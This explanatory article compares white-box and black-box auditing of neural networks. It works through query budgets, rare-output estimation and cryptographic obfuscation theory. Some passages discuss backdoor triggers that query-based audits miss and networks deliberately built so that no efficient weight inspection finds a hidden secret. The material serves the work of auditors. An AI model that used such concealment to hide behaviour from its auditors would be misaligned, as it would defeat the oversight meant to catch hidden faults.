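# White-box access to neural networks: what the weights reveal that queries cannot, and what they only reveal faster

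## Two ways to examine a network, and two kinds of advantage

White-box access to a neural network means access to its complete description, which consists of the architecture and the weights. The architecture determines the arithmetic the network performs, and the weights are the millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training. With black-box access, an examiner can only send the network inputs and read its outputs. Both terms come from software testing and computer security. The distinction has become important in AI oversight because outside auditors look for dangerous abilities and hidden faults in the most capable systems, but the companies behind many of those systems keep the weights to themselves.

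An auditor who holds the weights can run the network, and so can do everything that an auditor with only queries can do. The weights could also offer two kinds of advantage. They could let the auditor answer questions that no feasible amount of testing would answer, or they could reduce the work needed to reach conclusions that the test results already support. An auditor with only queries could make up for the second advantage with a faster computer or a better algorithm, but not for the first, because the test results would lack the necessary information.

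### What each level of access provides

A neural network computes a function. Its input is a list of numbers that represents an image or a piece of text. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces the output. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

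The numbers a network computes between its input and its output are its activations. Because every step is ordinary arithmetic, calculus also gives the rate at which a chosen output would change if a single input number or weight changed slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Training uses gradients, and an auditor can also use them to search for inputs that produce a particular output.

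*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts forms of access by what they let an auditor do. Black-box access allows only queries, each of which sends one input and receives one output. White-box access gives the auditor everything, including the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the network (train it further). Grey-box access falls in between and reveals only some internals, such as token probabilities or the activations of selected units. The form of grey-box access closest to white-box is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the network through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This protects the developer against theft and barely limits the auditor, since every technique in their comparison except copying remains possible. They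 treat access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results as a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access.

The borders between these levels are not quite settled. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. They count as black-box some privileges well beyond plain queries, such as reading a model's raw chain of reasoning or testing earlier versions from the middle of training. The narrow meaning of black-box access, in which the auditor only chooses inputs and sees outputs, is the useful one for theory. It is also close to common practice. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often give outside evaluators only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose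 AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

### Behavioural facts and implementation facts

Some facts about a network depend only on its input-output function, so that any two networks which compute the same function share them. These are behavioural facts. Whether some prompt of fewer than fifty tokens makes a model print a particular password is a behavioural fact, even if nobody ever finds the prompt. (A language model that picks its tokens at random still has an input-output function in this sense. The function assigns each input a probability distribution over responses, and a single query yields one draw from it.)

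Implementation facts concern the weights, the activations or the training, and two networks with the same function may differ in them. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, rearranges many individual weights but leaves every output unchanged. That difference matters little. A more significant one would be a unit whose activation rises whenever the input is in French but whose outgoing weights are all zero, so the network never uses what the unit computes. No query can reveal this unit, because deleting it would leave every output the same, but an auditor could easily detect it with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

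Further training can move the idle unit's outgoing weights away from zero. The network would then respond to French text in a way that its twin without the unit would have to learn from scratch. So two networks that behave identically today can develop differently under the same fine-tuning. Some implementation facts can't be recovered even from the weights. Different training data can in principle produce the same weights, and only outside-the-box access would then show which data was used.

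### Why the number of queries matters

In principle, queries can reveal every behavioural fact about a network. A digital system accepts only finitely many inputs up to any given length, so an auditor who tried them all would have a complete table of the function. Defining the deeper kind of advantage as access to what queries could never show therefore fails for behavioural facts.

Nobody can fill in the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different inputs of just ten tokens. Casper and colleagues argue that audits in general face too many possible inputs for complete coverage, so black-box evaluators have to use heuristics to choose inputs that seem relevant. A useful definition therefore has to include a query budget, the number of queries the auditor may make.

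The query model from theoretical computer science, as *On the black-box complexity of Sperner's Lemma* sets it out, counts the queries an algorithm makes and ignores all other computation. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) lists black-box, query and oracle complexity as names for this measure, and notes its place in cryptography, where researchers ask how little information suffices to break a secret code. Ignoring computation is unrealistic for any real auditor, but it helps separate what queries cannot reveal from what is too hard to compute. If an imaginary auditor with unlimited computation still cannot answer a question after making the permitted number of queries, the weights offer an informational advantage. If the imaginary auditor can answer it but a real one lacks the computation to do so, the advantage is computational.

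Leaving aside the questions that a few queries answer cheaply, where the weights add nothing, three cases remain:

1. No number of queries suffices. This happens only with implementation facts, and the advantage of the weights is informational under every budget.
2. Enough queries would settle the matter, but the number is out of reach, however much computing the auditor has. The advantage is informational under any realistic budget and would disappear under a fantastic one.
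3. A modest number of queries pins down the answer, but extracting it from them takes an infeasible amount of computing. The advantage is computational.

### Two programs with a 128-bit secret

Two small programs show how much the second and third cases differ. Each contains a 128-bit secret that anyone who reads the plain code can find immediately.

One program takes a 128-bit input and outputs 1 if the input equals the secret, and 0 otherwise. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) describes deciding whether a black box ever outputs 1 as the hardest simple problem about black boxes. Williams imagines an adversary who returns 0 to every query until the last one, so the examiner needs 2^n queries in the worst case for an n-bit input. If the 128-bit secret is random, the average is half of that, about 2^127 or 1.7 × 10^38 queries, which would take some 5 × 10^21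 years at a billion queries a second.

Better computers do not help the examiner, because each wrong guess returns a zero that eliminates one candidate and leaves all the others equally likely. The code, however, contains a comparison with a fixed number, and that number is the secret. A programmer can try to hide the comparison through obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code. For any budget a real auditor could have, the reader's advantage is informational.

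The other program is a keyed pseudorandom function. It mixes its input with a secret 128-bit key and outputs one bit, and nobody without the key can feasibly tell the outputs from coin flips. Encrypting the input with the cipher AES-128 and keeping only the first bit of each encrypted block is a practical example.

Queries are very informative here. A wrong key matches any given output about half the time, so each new output eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys. After m queries, the expected number of wrong keys left is about 2^128 / 2^m, which is one after 128 queries and about 1/4,000 after 140. An auditor with unlimited computation could stop after 140 queries, check every key against the data, and almost certainly be left with only the right one. A real auditor would need about 2^128 steps to go through all the keys.

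No theorem rules out a shortcut. The evidence against one is that cryptographers have searched hard without finding it, and recently AI systems have searched too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced a new attack on a shortened version of AES, which does not affect systems in use. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, notes that the attack reaches seven of the cipher's ten rounds and considers it more significant that the model found nothing stronger.

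A second result from 2026 looks more threatening, but it does not speed up the search for a cipher's key. OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form, does not need exponential time. The search for a key can be written as such a formula. However, Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm brings no general speed-up for problems that must be translated into 3-SAT, because the translation can add many variables. For a cipher, the formula needs thousands of variables for the intermediate bits of the encryption, on top of the 128 for the key. A modest reduction of an exponent in the thousands does not bring it below 128, the exponent for trying every key.

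Still, the two programs differ in whether a shortcut is possible. If someone found a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check (that is, if P = NP), they could quickly compute the key from 140 output bits, but the secret input would be as hard to find by querying as before. Both secrets are facts about behaviour, and an auditor can read either one from the code in a moment. How quickly an auditor gets an answer from the weights therefore doesn't show which kind of advantage the weights gave. To determine that, the auditor has to work out which answers the queries had not ruled out.

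### The price of seeing rare behaviour

Real networks seldom resemble either program exactly, but the secret input has a familiar relative: a harmful response that appears on very few inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) states the problem formally. Draw an input x at random from a distribution D, run the model M on it, and let C be a test that returns 1 if the output has the property of concern. The quantity to estimate is

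p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1].

If p is larger than about 1/n, n random samples give a usable estimate. Below that, the samples will probably contain no examples.

If each response shows the behaviour with probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so an auditor needs about 3/p samples. A response with a probability of one in a million takes about three million samples, and one in a billion takes about three billion. At one query a second, the first would take about five weeks and the second about 95 years. Auditors can run many queries at once to save time, but they still need the same number of queries.

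The same calculation in reverse gives the rule of three that regulators apply to drug trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if a side effect does not occur among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. The side effect's absence from the trial does not show that the drug never causes it. An auditor who sends a model ten queries a second can make about six million queries in a week. If all the responses are harmless, the auditor can exclude, with 95% confidence, rates above one in two million. The audit would still have a more than 99% chance of missing a behaviour with a rate of one in a billion. If a model without the behaviour could have produced the same responses, analysing them further would not help either, and the gap is informational.

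Once a model is deployed, the public makes far more queries than the auditor did. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that events almost impossible to see in testing will occur often enough to matter at the scale of current deployment. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion response turns up about once a day.

Some methods do better than blind sampling without the weights, but they need a measurable signal from the queries they sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) samples many responses to each query and records the fraction that show the behaviour, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. Many queries have small but non-zero values, often below 0.01. The method then tracks how the largest values grow as the set of queries grows, and extrapolates to the number of queries expected in deployment. This is a sensible approach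 when only a small number of queries can be tested and risk rises gradually across them. It would not help against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a special trigger in the input sets off, if every query without the trigger has an elicitation probability of zero, because there would be no trend to extrapolate.

Grey-box access can sharply reduce the number of queries needed in one particular situation, when the auditor already knows the prompt and the exact wording of the feared response, and the response is rare only because tokens are chosen at random. If the interface returns the probability of each token in a supplied text, the auditor can multiply these to get the probability of the whole response from a single pass through the network, even if that probability is one in a billion or smaller. Estimating it from plain outputs would take billions of samples.

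More often the auditor does not know the prompt and has to search for it. Search can find a failure long before random sampling would if inputs close to the bad one already produce slightly suspicious outputs. The secret-input program is so hard to search because it has no such inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. An auditor who has found a single bad prompt knows that p is above zero, provided that the prompt can occur in use, but may not know whether users will meet the failure every day or never.

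## Cryptographic definitions of learning nothing beyond queries

An auditor hopes that a network's weights reveal more than queries do. Cryptographers have mostly worked on the opposite problem of publishing a program that others can run without learning anything else from its code, such as a key stored inside it. To judge whether a way of scrambling code achieves this, they needed an exact definition of "learning nothing else". Their definitions also distinguish information that queries cannot provide from information that the code only makes faster to obtain.

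### Replacing the reader with a simulator

Cryptographers define learning nothing beyond queries by comparing two algorithms, because nobody can list everything that a person might learn from a piece of code. The first, called the reader, receives a program's scrambled code and computes an answer from it. The second, called the simulator, can only send inputs to the program and read the outputs. If the simulator gives each answer about as often as the reader does, the reader gained nothing by having the code. If every efficient reader has a matching simulator, the scrambled code reveals nothing beyond what queries give.

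A simulator can succeed without knowing the secret in the previous section's secret-input program, which outputs 1 on a single secret input and 0 on everything else. A reader can always run the scrambled code on some guesses, so the simulator sends the same guesses as queries. If a guess is right, the simulator knows the whole program, so it scrambles a copy and runs the reader on it. If every guess fails, the simulator picks a random secret, scrambles a program containing it, and runs the reader on that instead. If the scrambling is good, the reader cannot tell this substitute from the original, so its answers have nearly the same probabilities. Bitansky and Canetti (2013) explain in *On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation* that the list of guesses that matter is short enough for an efficient simulator to store.

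### Virtual black-box obfuscation

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) formalised the idea. Its main definition concerns circuits, which are programs with a fixed input length, like a network with a maximum input length. An obfuscator O is a randomised algorithm that turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function. If P has size s, the size of O(P) must be at most some fixed polynomial in s, such as s³. Without this limit, a complete table of inputs and outputs would count as an obfuscated program.

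The remaining condition is the virtual black-box property. For every efficient reader A there must be an efficient simulator S and a negligible function α such that, for every program P in the class under consideration,

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^s) = 1]| ≤ α(s).

Here A(O(P)) is the single bit that the reader outputs when given the scrambled code. The notation S^P means that the simulator can query P but cannot see its code. The string 1^s, which is s ones, gives the simulator the size of P. The probabilities are over the random choices of O, A and S. "Efficient" means running in time at most polynomial in the size of the input. The error term α(s) is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/s^c for every constant c. For example, 2^−s is negligible, but 1/s^10 is not.

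The definition limits the reader's answer to a single bit because a reader with longer answers could copy out O(P). No efficient simulator could match that for a function that is hard to learn, because it would have to write a working program from queries alone. One bit still covers every yes-or-no question about P, including questions about its implementation, such as whether the original code contained an idle unit.

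The definition fixes the simulator after the reader but before the program, so the simulator may depend on the reader but must work for every program in the class.

The plain code of the secret-input program fails this test. Suppose the reader outputs the secret's first bit, which it can always find in the code. The simulator's queries almost certainly return only zeros, whatever the secret is, so it outputs 1 with nearly the same probability whether that bit is 1 or 0. That probability must therefore differ from the reader's by about a half or more in at least one of the two cases. Scrambled code can do better. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, compare the scrambled program to a public password checker and report that Canetti and Wee had each shown how to build one under certain hardness assumptions. Roughly, the published code contains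 a fingerprint of the secret that is easy to compute from a correct guess and hard to invert.

The plain code of the keyed pseudorandom function also fails to meet the definition of virtual black-box obfuscation, because a reader can copy a bit of the key from the code, while an efficient simulator sees only outputs that look random. The definition therefore forbids both informational and computational leaks, and does not distinguish between them.

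### Giving the simulator unlimited computing

Bitansky and Canetti introduced a definition in 2010 that does tell them apart. In virtual grey-box obfuscation the simulator may compute for as long as it likes, but it can still make only polynomially many queries. For every efficient reader A and every polynomial p there must be a simulator S and a polynomial q such that, for every sufficiently large n and every program P in the class with n-bit inputs,

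|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P[q(n)](1^s) = 1]| ≤ 1/p(n).

P[q(n)] is a black box that answers at most q(n) queries and then stops. The error bound 1/p(n) is looser than a negligible one, but p can be any polynomial, and the simulator may make more queries to achieve a smaller error.

Unlimited computing doesn't help the simulator with the secret-input program, because it can't compute the secret input from a row of zeros. The plain code therefore fails again, and Bitansky and Canetti note that the two definitions are equivalent for a program with a single secret input. For the keyed function, however, a simulator with unlimited computing can find the key from about 140 queries, write out the plain program and run the reader on it. The plain code therefore passes, even though the key is in full view.

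That is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to protect a key. Bitansky and Canetti acknowledge that their definition means little for cryptographic functions like this one, and recommend it mainly for programs that even a learner with unlimited computation could not work out from polynomially many queries. The same weakness makes the definition useful for classifying an auditor's advantage. If code satisfies the grey-box definition, polynomially many queries already determine whatever an efficient reader learns from it, so any remaining advantage is computational.

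A still weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that the scrambled versions of two programs look alike if the programs have the same size and compute the same function. Bitansky and Canetti prove that this amounts to giving the simulator unlimited queries as well as unlimited computing. Such a simulator can learn every behavioural fact but no implementation fact. The three definitions thus correspond to the three cases in the previous section:

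| Definition | Simulator's computing | Simulator's queries | What an efficient reader may still gain from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | Unlimited | Unlimited | Any behavioural fact |
| Virtual grey-box obfuscation | Unlimited | Polynomially many | Facts that the queries determine but that are too hard to compute from them |
| Virtual black-box obfuscation | Polynomial | Polynomially many | Nothing |

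All three definitions require the reader to be efficient. A reader with unlimited computation could run any scrambled secret-input program on all 2^128 inputs and find the secret. Even well-scrambled code determines the whole function, so these definitions measure what a reader can feasibly extract from it.

Bitansky and Canetti wanted to publish many scrambled secret-input programs side by side. The simulator's list of guesses can then become too long, because a reader who discovers one secret may use it to choose guesses for the next. With t programs, the number of inputs the simulator might have to try grows roughly like n^t, which is no longer polynomial once t grows with n. A simulator with unlimited computing can work out which guesses matter after each discovery, so it needs only polynomially many queries.

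### Which programs can be obfuscated

Proofs of virtual black-box security exist only for restricted classes of programs, many of them similar to the secret-input program. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, extended these proofs to programs that apply some function to the input and check whether the result equals a hidden target. Their proof assumes that learning with errors, a standard problem about noisy linear equations, is hard.

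*Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, 2014) studies a broader class that resembles the rare trigger. A class of programs is evasive if, for every fixed input, a program drawn at random from the class almost certainly outputs 0. The paper's example is a software patch that recognises a few dangerous inputs. An attacker could find those inputs by studying the patch and then use them against unpatched computers. For evasive classes, the black-box and grey-box definitions coincide on average over the choice of program, because the simulator needs no queries. It draws another program from the class, scrambles it and runs the reader on that. So if scrambled code of this kind leaks anything, some of the leak is informational.

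The main positive result for general circuits concerns the grey-box definition. *On Virtual Grey Box Obfuscation for General Circuits* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) showed that this definition is equivalent to a condition stated without simulators, called strong indistinguishability obfuscation. The condition requires that if, for each fixed input, two random ways of choosing a program almost always yield programs with the same output, then no efficient reader can tell the scrambled results apart. For example, a scrambled secret-input program with a random secret must look like a scrambled program that always outputs 0. Ordinary indistinguishability obfuscation does not require this, because the two programs differ on one input.

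One direction of the equivalence is straightforward. For the other, Bitansky and colleagues construct a simulator that narrows down the possible programs, in two alternating steps:

1. The simulator looks for an input on which the remaining candidates disagree as evenly as possible, and queries it. Each answer eliminates at least a fraction ε of the candidates. If a program takes b bits to describe, there are at most 2^b candidates at the start, so this can go on for only about b/ε queries. After that, all but a fraction ε of the candidates agree on any given input.
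2. The reader may contain information that lets it recognise a few unusual candidates. Strong indistinguishability guarantees a short list of inputs on which every such candidate departs from the majority somewhere. The simulator queries the whole list. If the real program departs from the majority, at most a fraction ε of the candidates survive and the simulator returns to step 1. If it does not, the reader cannot distinguish it from a random remaining candidate, so the simulator scrambles one of those and runs the reader on it.

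Step 1 keeps halving the candidates for the keyed function until only the key is left. It makes no queries for the secret-input program, because the candidates already agree on almost every input. The number of queries is polynomial in both cases, but finding the best input to query can take an enormous amount of computation, so the proof does not give a black-box simulator in general.

It is less certain whether anyone can build such an obfuscator. Bitansky and colleagues obtain one for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input's length, if there is a secure encoding that lets people add and multiply hidden numbers in limited ways and test whether the result is zero, but reveals nothing else. This is a strong assumption. It implies, for instance, that no algorithm can take an arbitrary circuit with n inputs and decide, in time 2^o(n) multiplied by a polynomial in the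 circuit's size, whether the circuit ever outputs 1. Here 2^o(n) means slower growth than 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict this. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm handles formulas whose clauses each have a fixed number of variables. Translating a general circuit into such a formula adds variables, which causes the same problem as when translating a cipher.

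*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* derives indistinguishability obfuscation from four hardness assumptions that are better established than those used before. This does not by itself give grey-box obfuscation, which has a stronger definition. In the journal version of their paper, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2016) suggest that the indistinguishability obfuscators available at the time might also meet that definition, but they do not prove it.

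### Programs at the two extremes

For some functions, the code reveals nothing about the function that queries cannot. A network with one linear layer computes w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights. Querying the all-zero input gives b. Querying each of the d inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and subtracting b, gives the weights one at a time. After d + 1 queries, the examiner can write an equivalent program. Barak and colleagues point out that any function an efficient algorithm can learn exactly from queries is trivially obfuscatable, because the publisher can run the learning algorithm and release the program it writes. The original code might contain implementation facts, but the released program cannot, because the learning algorithm had no access to that code. According to Bitansky and colleagues, an earlier definition by Hada was so strict that only learnable programs could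 meet it.

At the other extreme, Barak and colleagues constructed functions for which every version of the code leaks information that queries do not. Their construction uses two random secrets, a and b. One program, C, outputs b on input a and zeros on everything else. Another program, D, takes a program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. A single program combines C and D, with a switch that selects between them. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the C part to the D part and get a 1. Someone with only queries will almost certainly never find a, or a program that turns a into b, and so cannot distinguish C from a program that always outputs zeros. The leak arises because code, unlike a list of query results, is a short description of a function that can be given to another program. The construction has to change for circuits, because the scrambled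 C may be too long for D's fixed-length input. In that version, D gives out a in encrypted form and computes on encrypted bits one gate at a time, so the reader can run C on a without seeing a, and D reveals a if the encrypted result is b. In the final construction, an efficient reader can recover the entire original source from any program with the same function, while queries do not reveal even one particular bit of it. This requires only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist.

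The kind of advantage the reader has here depends on the type of program. If programs accept inputs of any length, even a simulator with unlimited computing power fails, and Bitansky and Canetti conclude that no general grey-box obfuscator exists for such programs. In the circuit version, such a simulator can break the encryption, so the known counterexample shows only a computational advantage. Bitansky and Canetti could not rule out a grey-box obfuscator for all circuits.

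### From scrambled programs to trained networks

These definitions apply to an obfuscator and a class of programs, whereas a trained network is one fixed program that no obfuscator has processed. If the class contains only that network, the definitions hold trivially, because the simulator can have the network's weights written into it and needs no queries. Barak and colleagues similarly warn that treating program size as a constant would make obfuscation trivial.

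A precise version of the question must specify what the simulator does not know. For example, the training data could contain a random secret. The question is then whether, across the networks that training might produce, someone who reads the weights can learn more about the secret than any simulator can. There is no proof either way for ordinary training. Research on undetectable backdoors has produced proofs, but for networks deliberately built to hide a secret.

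The impossibility result shows that some functions leak in every version, but it does not imply that the weights of a particular network must leak something. Barak and colleagues describe their example as somewhat contrived. Considering only shallow networks would not exclude such functions, though, because under widely believed assumptions, Barak and colleagues can build them from constant-depth circuits of threshold gates. Like a simple artificial neuron, a threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and switches on when the sum exceeds a certain value.

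The definitions of obfuscation cover every efficient algorithm that might read the weights, including those no one has thought of yet. The difficulty people have reading a network's weights today is therefore little evidence that the network is obfuscated. The Black-Box Hypothesis is a separate conjecture about whether circuits in general are easier to analyse with access to their code.

Networks can implement circuits, so somebody could build a network that contains a well-scrambled program with a secret input. If the hardness assumptions hold, no efficient method of reading weights will find that secret, although it would be easy to find if the same function were written plainly. Under those assumptions, no efficient weight-reading method can work on all networks, because success depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself. A method that works on ordinarily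 trained networks may fail on one that an adversary has built.

The definitions also protect the answers to all yes-or-no questions at once, while auditors usually want something more specific. If a definition isn't met, some reader can answer some question better with the code than with queries, but an auditor may not care about that question. Meeting a definition also doesn't guarantee that a trigger stays hidden. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, scrambled code can hide every yes-or-no fact about a program and still let a reader find an input on which it outputs 1. A program may have a great many such inputs, and knowing one need not settle any particular question about the code. If the number of such inputs is only polynomial, hiding the facts also hides the inputs.

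Finally, the guarantees are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as programs grow and don't limit leakage at any particular size. An obfuscator that leaked everything from programs with fewer than a trillion gates could still satisfy the black-box definition if it worked well enough on larger ones. "Polynomially many" queries can also be far more than anyone could make in practice. For a network with a billion weights, a quadratic number of queries is about 10^18, which would take an auditor about three billion years at ten queries a second. The grey-box definition would still allow a simulator to make them. A leak that is computational under that definition can therefore be informational for an auditor who can make only a realistic number of queries.

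### What the reader already knows

The definition so far assumes that the reader starts with only the code. Real readers know other things, so Goldwasser and Kalai give the reader and the simulator the same extra string z, called auxiliary input, and still require the simulator to match the reader. They distinguish independent auxiliary input from dependent auxiliary input. Independent input is fixed before the program is drawn at random from its class, so it can reflect only general knowledge. Dependent input may contain information about the particular program.

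In one of their examples, an assistant receives a scrambled program that decrypts only messages about travel. A month later the assistant receives another that contains the same key but decrypts only messages about recruiting. Because the programs share a key, each one is dependent auxiliary input for someone reading the other, so a guarantee that covers a program only in isolation would be of little use.

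Obfuscation is much harder under this definition. Goldwasser and Kalai prove, without any hardness assumption, that some natural classes of cryptographic programs cannot be obfuscated even when the auxiliary input is independent. These programs release an output only to a user who supplies the solution to an attached puzzle. However, any obfuscator that works for the secret-input program without auxiliary input also works when the reader has independent auxiliary input.

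Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, extended the negative result to all pseudorandom functions, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Their argument for the dependent case shows how information can help someone who has the code but not someone limited to queries. They choose enough inputs that the function's combined outputs on them are much longer than the scrambled code. They then encrypt a bit so that only someone who supplies a short program reproducing all those outputs can decrypt it. Anyone with the scrambled code already has such a program. Someone with only queries can collect all the outputs, but they look random, and no efficient method can compress them into a short program.

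A simulator with unlimited computing power would get past this obstacle by finding the key and writing the short program itself. More generally, Bitansky and Canetti show that any obfuscator that meets the grey-box definition still meets it when the reader has auxiliary input. Auxiliary input can give the reader a new computational advantage over someone with queries, but it cannot make grey-box obfuscated code reveal anything that the simulator could not work out from its queries.

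Auditors may hold a good deal of auxiliary input, including the training data, the developer's documents and earlier versions of the model. A fair comparison between white-box and black-box access has to give both auditors the same material, though it may still be more useful to one of them. For example, if both have the model's weights from before its last round of fine-tuning, the white-box auditor can subtract them from the current weights to see exactly what changed, but the black-box auditor can't because they don't have the current weights.

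## Whether reading a circuit speeds up deciding what it does

An auditor who cares only about a network's behaviour can ignore facts about its implementation and ask whether having the code makes it faster to decide what the function does. It clearly does for some kinds of code, such as a logical formula made up of clauses that each join two literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula outputs 1 if the values of its n variables make every clause true, and 0 otherwise. Whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one assignment of values makes it output 1, is a fact about its behaviour.

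Someone who has the formula can decide, in time proportional to its length, whether it is satisfiable. Each clause has the form "a or b", which means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. Each of these implications becomes an arrow in a graph whose points stand for the variables and their negations. If a path of arrows leads from some variable x to not-x and another leads back, both values of x lead to a contradiction and the formula is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, a satisfying assignment exists. A standard graph algorithm checks all the variables in linear time.

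Someone who can only submit assignments and read the output has no such shortcut. The clauses "x or y" and "x or not-y" together force x to be true, so 2n clauses can rule out every assignment except one. The formula then computes the same function as the secret-input program, and telling it apart from an unsatisfiable formula takes on the order of 2^n queries. With 128 variables, a laptop can process the 256 clauses in well under a second, but making on the order of 2^128 queries is infeasible.

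*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same gap exists for read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that inspect one input bit at each step and never inspect the same bit twice along a path. Some input makes the program output 1 exactly when a path leads from the start to an accepting end, and such a path is easy to find. Reading some other kinds of code gives almost no advantage over querying. If a formula uses only "and" and "or" and contains each of its n variables once, about n² queries are enough to reconstruct it completely.

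### The Black-Box Hypothesis

All these forms of code are too restricted to express most programs compactly, but Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates, can do so. With enough gates, a circuit can carry out any computation of fixed length, including a neural network's. Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. An auditor who wants to know whether any input produces a harmful response faces this problem, if a circuit can also test the response for harm.

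In their 2001 paper on obfuscation, Barak and colleagues conjectured that access to a circuit never makes the difference between an efficient and an inefficient decision about its behaviour. This conjecture is now called the Black-Box Hypothesis. Impagliazzo and colleagues state it by comparing two algorithms that must decide whether a function f has some property F:

- The reader receives a circuit that computes f, and must answer in time polynomial in the circuit's size.
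- The examiner can only query f, but also receives the number of inputs n and an upper bound m on the size of a circuit for f. It must answer in time polynomial in n + m.

Both the reader and the examiner may use randomness and may be wrong with probability at most 1/3. The hypothesis states that if some reader can decide a property, some examiner can too. The converse holds because a reader can run the circuit to answer any query an examiner would make. The examiner receives the bound m to make the comparison fair, since the reader can see how large the circuit is.

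The hypothesis is a scaled-down version of Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1951. That theorem concerns programs that accept inputs of any length and may run forever. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide from the code which programs have it. A circuit with n input bits has only 2^n possible inputs, so an algorithm can decide any such property by computing the output for each one. A version for circuits therefore has to concern efficiency, and it has to allow for easy properties, such as whether a function gives the same output on all zeros as on all ones, which takes two queries to check.

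A proof of the hypothesis would prove that P differs from NP. If P = NP, circuit satisfiability would be a counterexample, because a reader could solve it in polynomial time while an examiner would still need on the order of 2^n queries. The size bound would not help the examiner, because a circuit with only about n gates can single out one secret input. Aaronson notes in *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* that if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could also learn circuits approximately. An examiner could then build a program that agrees with f on nearly all inputs, which would remove most of its computational disadvantage. Its informational disadvantage would remain, because the program could still be wrong on the secret input.

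Barak and colleagues disproved a stronger version of the Black-Box Hypothesis, assuming that one-way functions exist. The stronger version also covers readers that are right only about circuits from a chosen family. They chose the family of functions from their impossibility proof, which leak information however anyone scrambles them. The Black-Box Hypothesis covers only readers that are right about every circuit, and it remains open.

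### What a counterexample would make possible

Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false only if circuit satisfiability is fairly easy. They prove this for a class of counterexamples defined by a measure called sensitivity. A function f on n bits can be written as a table of its 2^n outputs. The sensitivity of a property F at f is the number of single-entry changes to this table that would change whether f has the property. For the property "outputs 1 on some input", the sensitivity at the all-zero function is 2^n, because changing any entry makes the function output 1 on some input.

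A property with high sensitivity takes many queries to decide. An examiner that skips a sensitive entry cannot distinguish f from the function that differs only at that entry, so the number of queries must grow in proportion to the sensitivity. Knowing a bound on the circuit's size helps little, because changing one entry adds only about n gates.

Suppose that a reader can decide F efficiently, and that for almost every n there is a function f* with sensitivity at least 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0, and a circuit of size only 2^o(n). The theorem is that circuits of size 2^o(n) can then decide satisfiability for all n-input circuits of size up to 2^o(n). The proof turns the reader for F into a detector of solutions:

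1. Start with the circuit C whose satisfiability is in question. A method by Valiant and Vazirani adds random conditions that each exclude about half of the solutions, and produces n new circuits. If C has no solution, neither do they. If C has any, then with probability at least 1/2 one of the new circuits has exactly one solution.
2. Choose a random string r and flip the input bits of each new circuit wherever r has a 1. This moves a single solution to a random position in the table.
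3. Combine each new circuit with f* by exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. If the new circuit has no solution, the combination computes f* itself. If it has one solution, the combination differs from f* in exactly one random entry.
4. Run the reader on each combination. If it gives a different answer from the one for f*, C is satisfiable.

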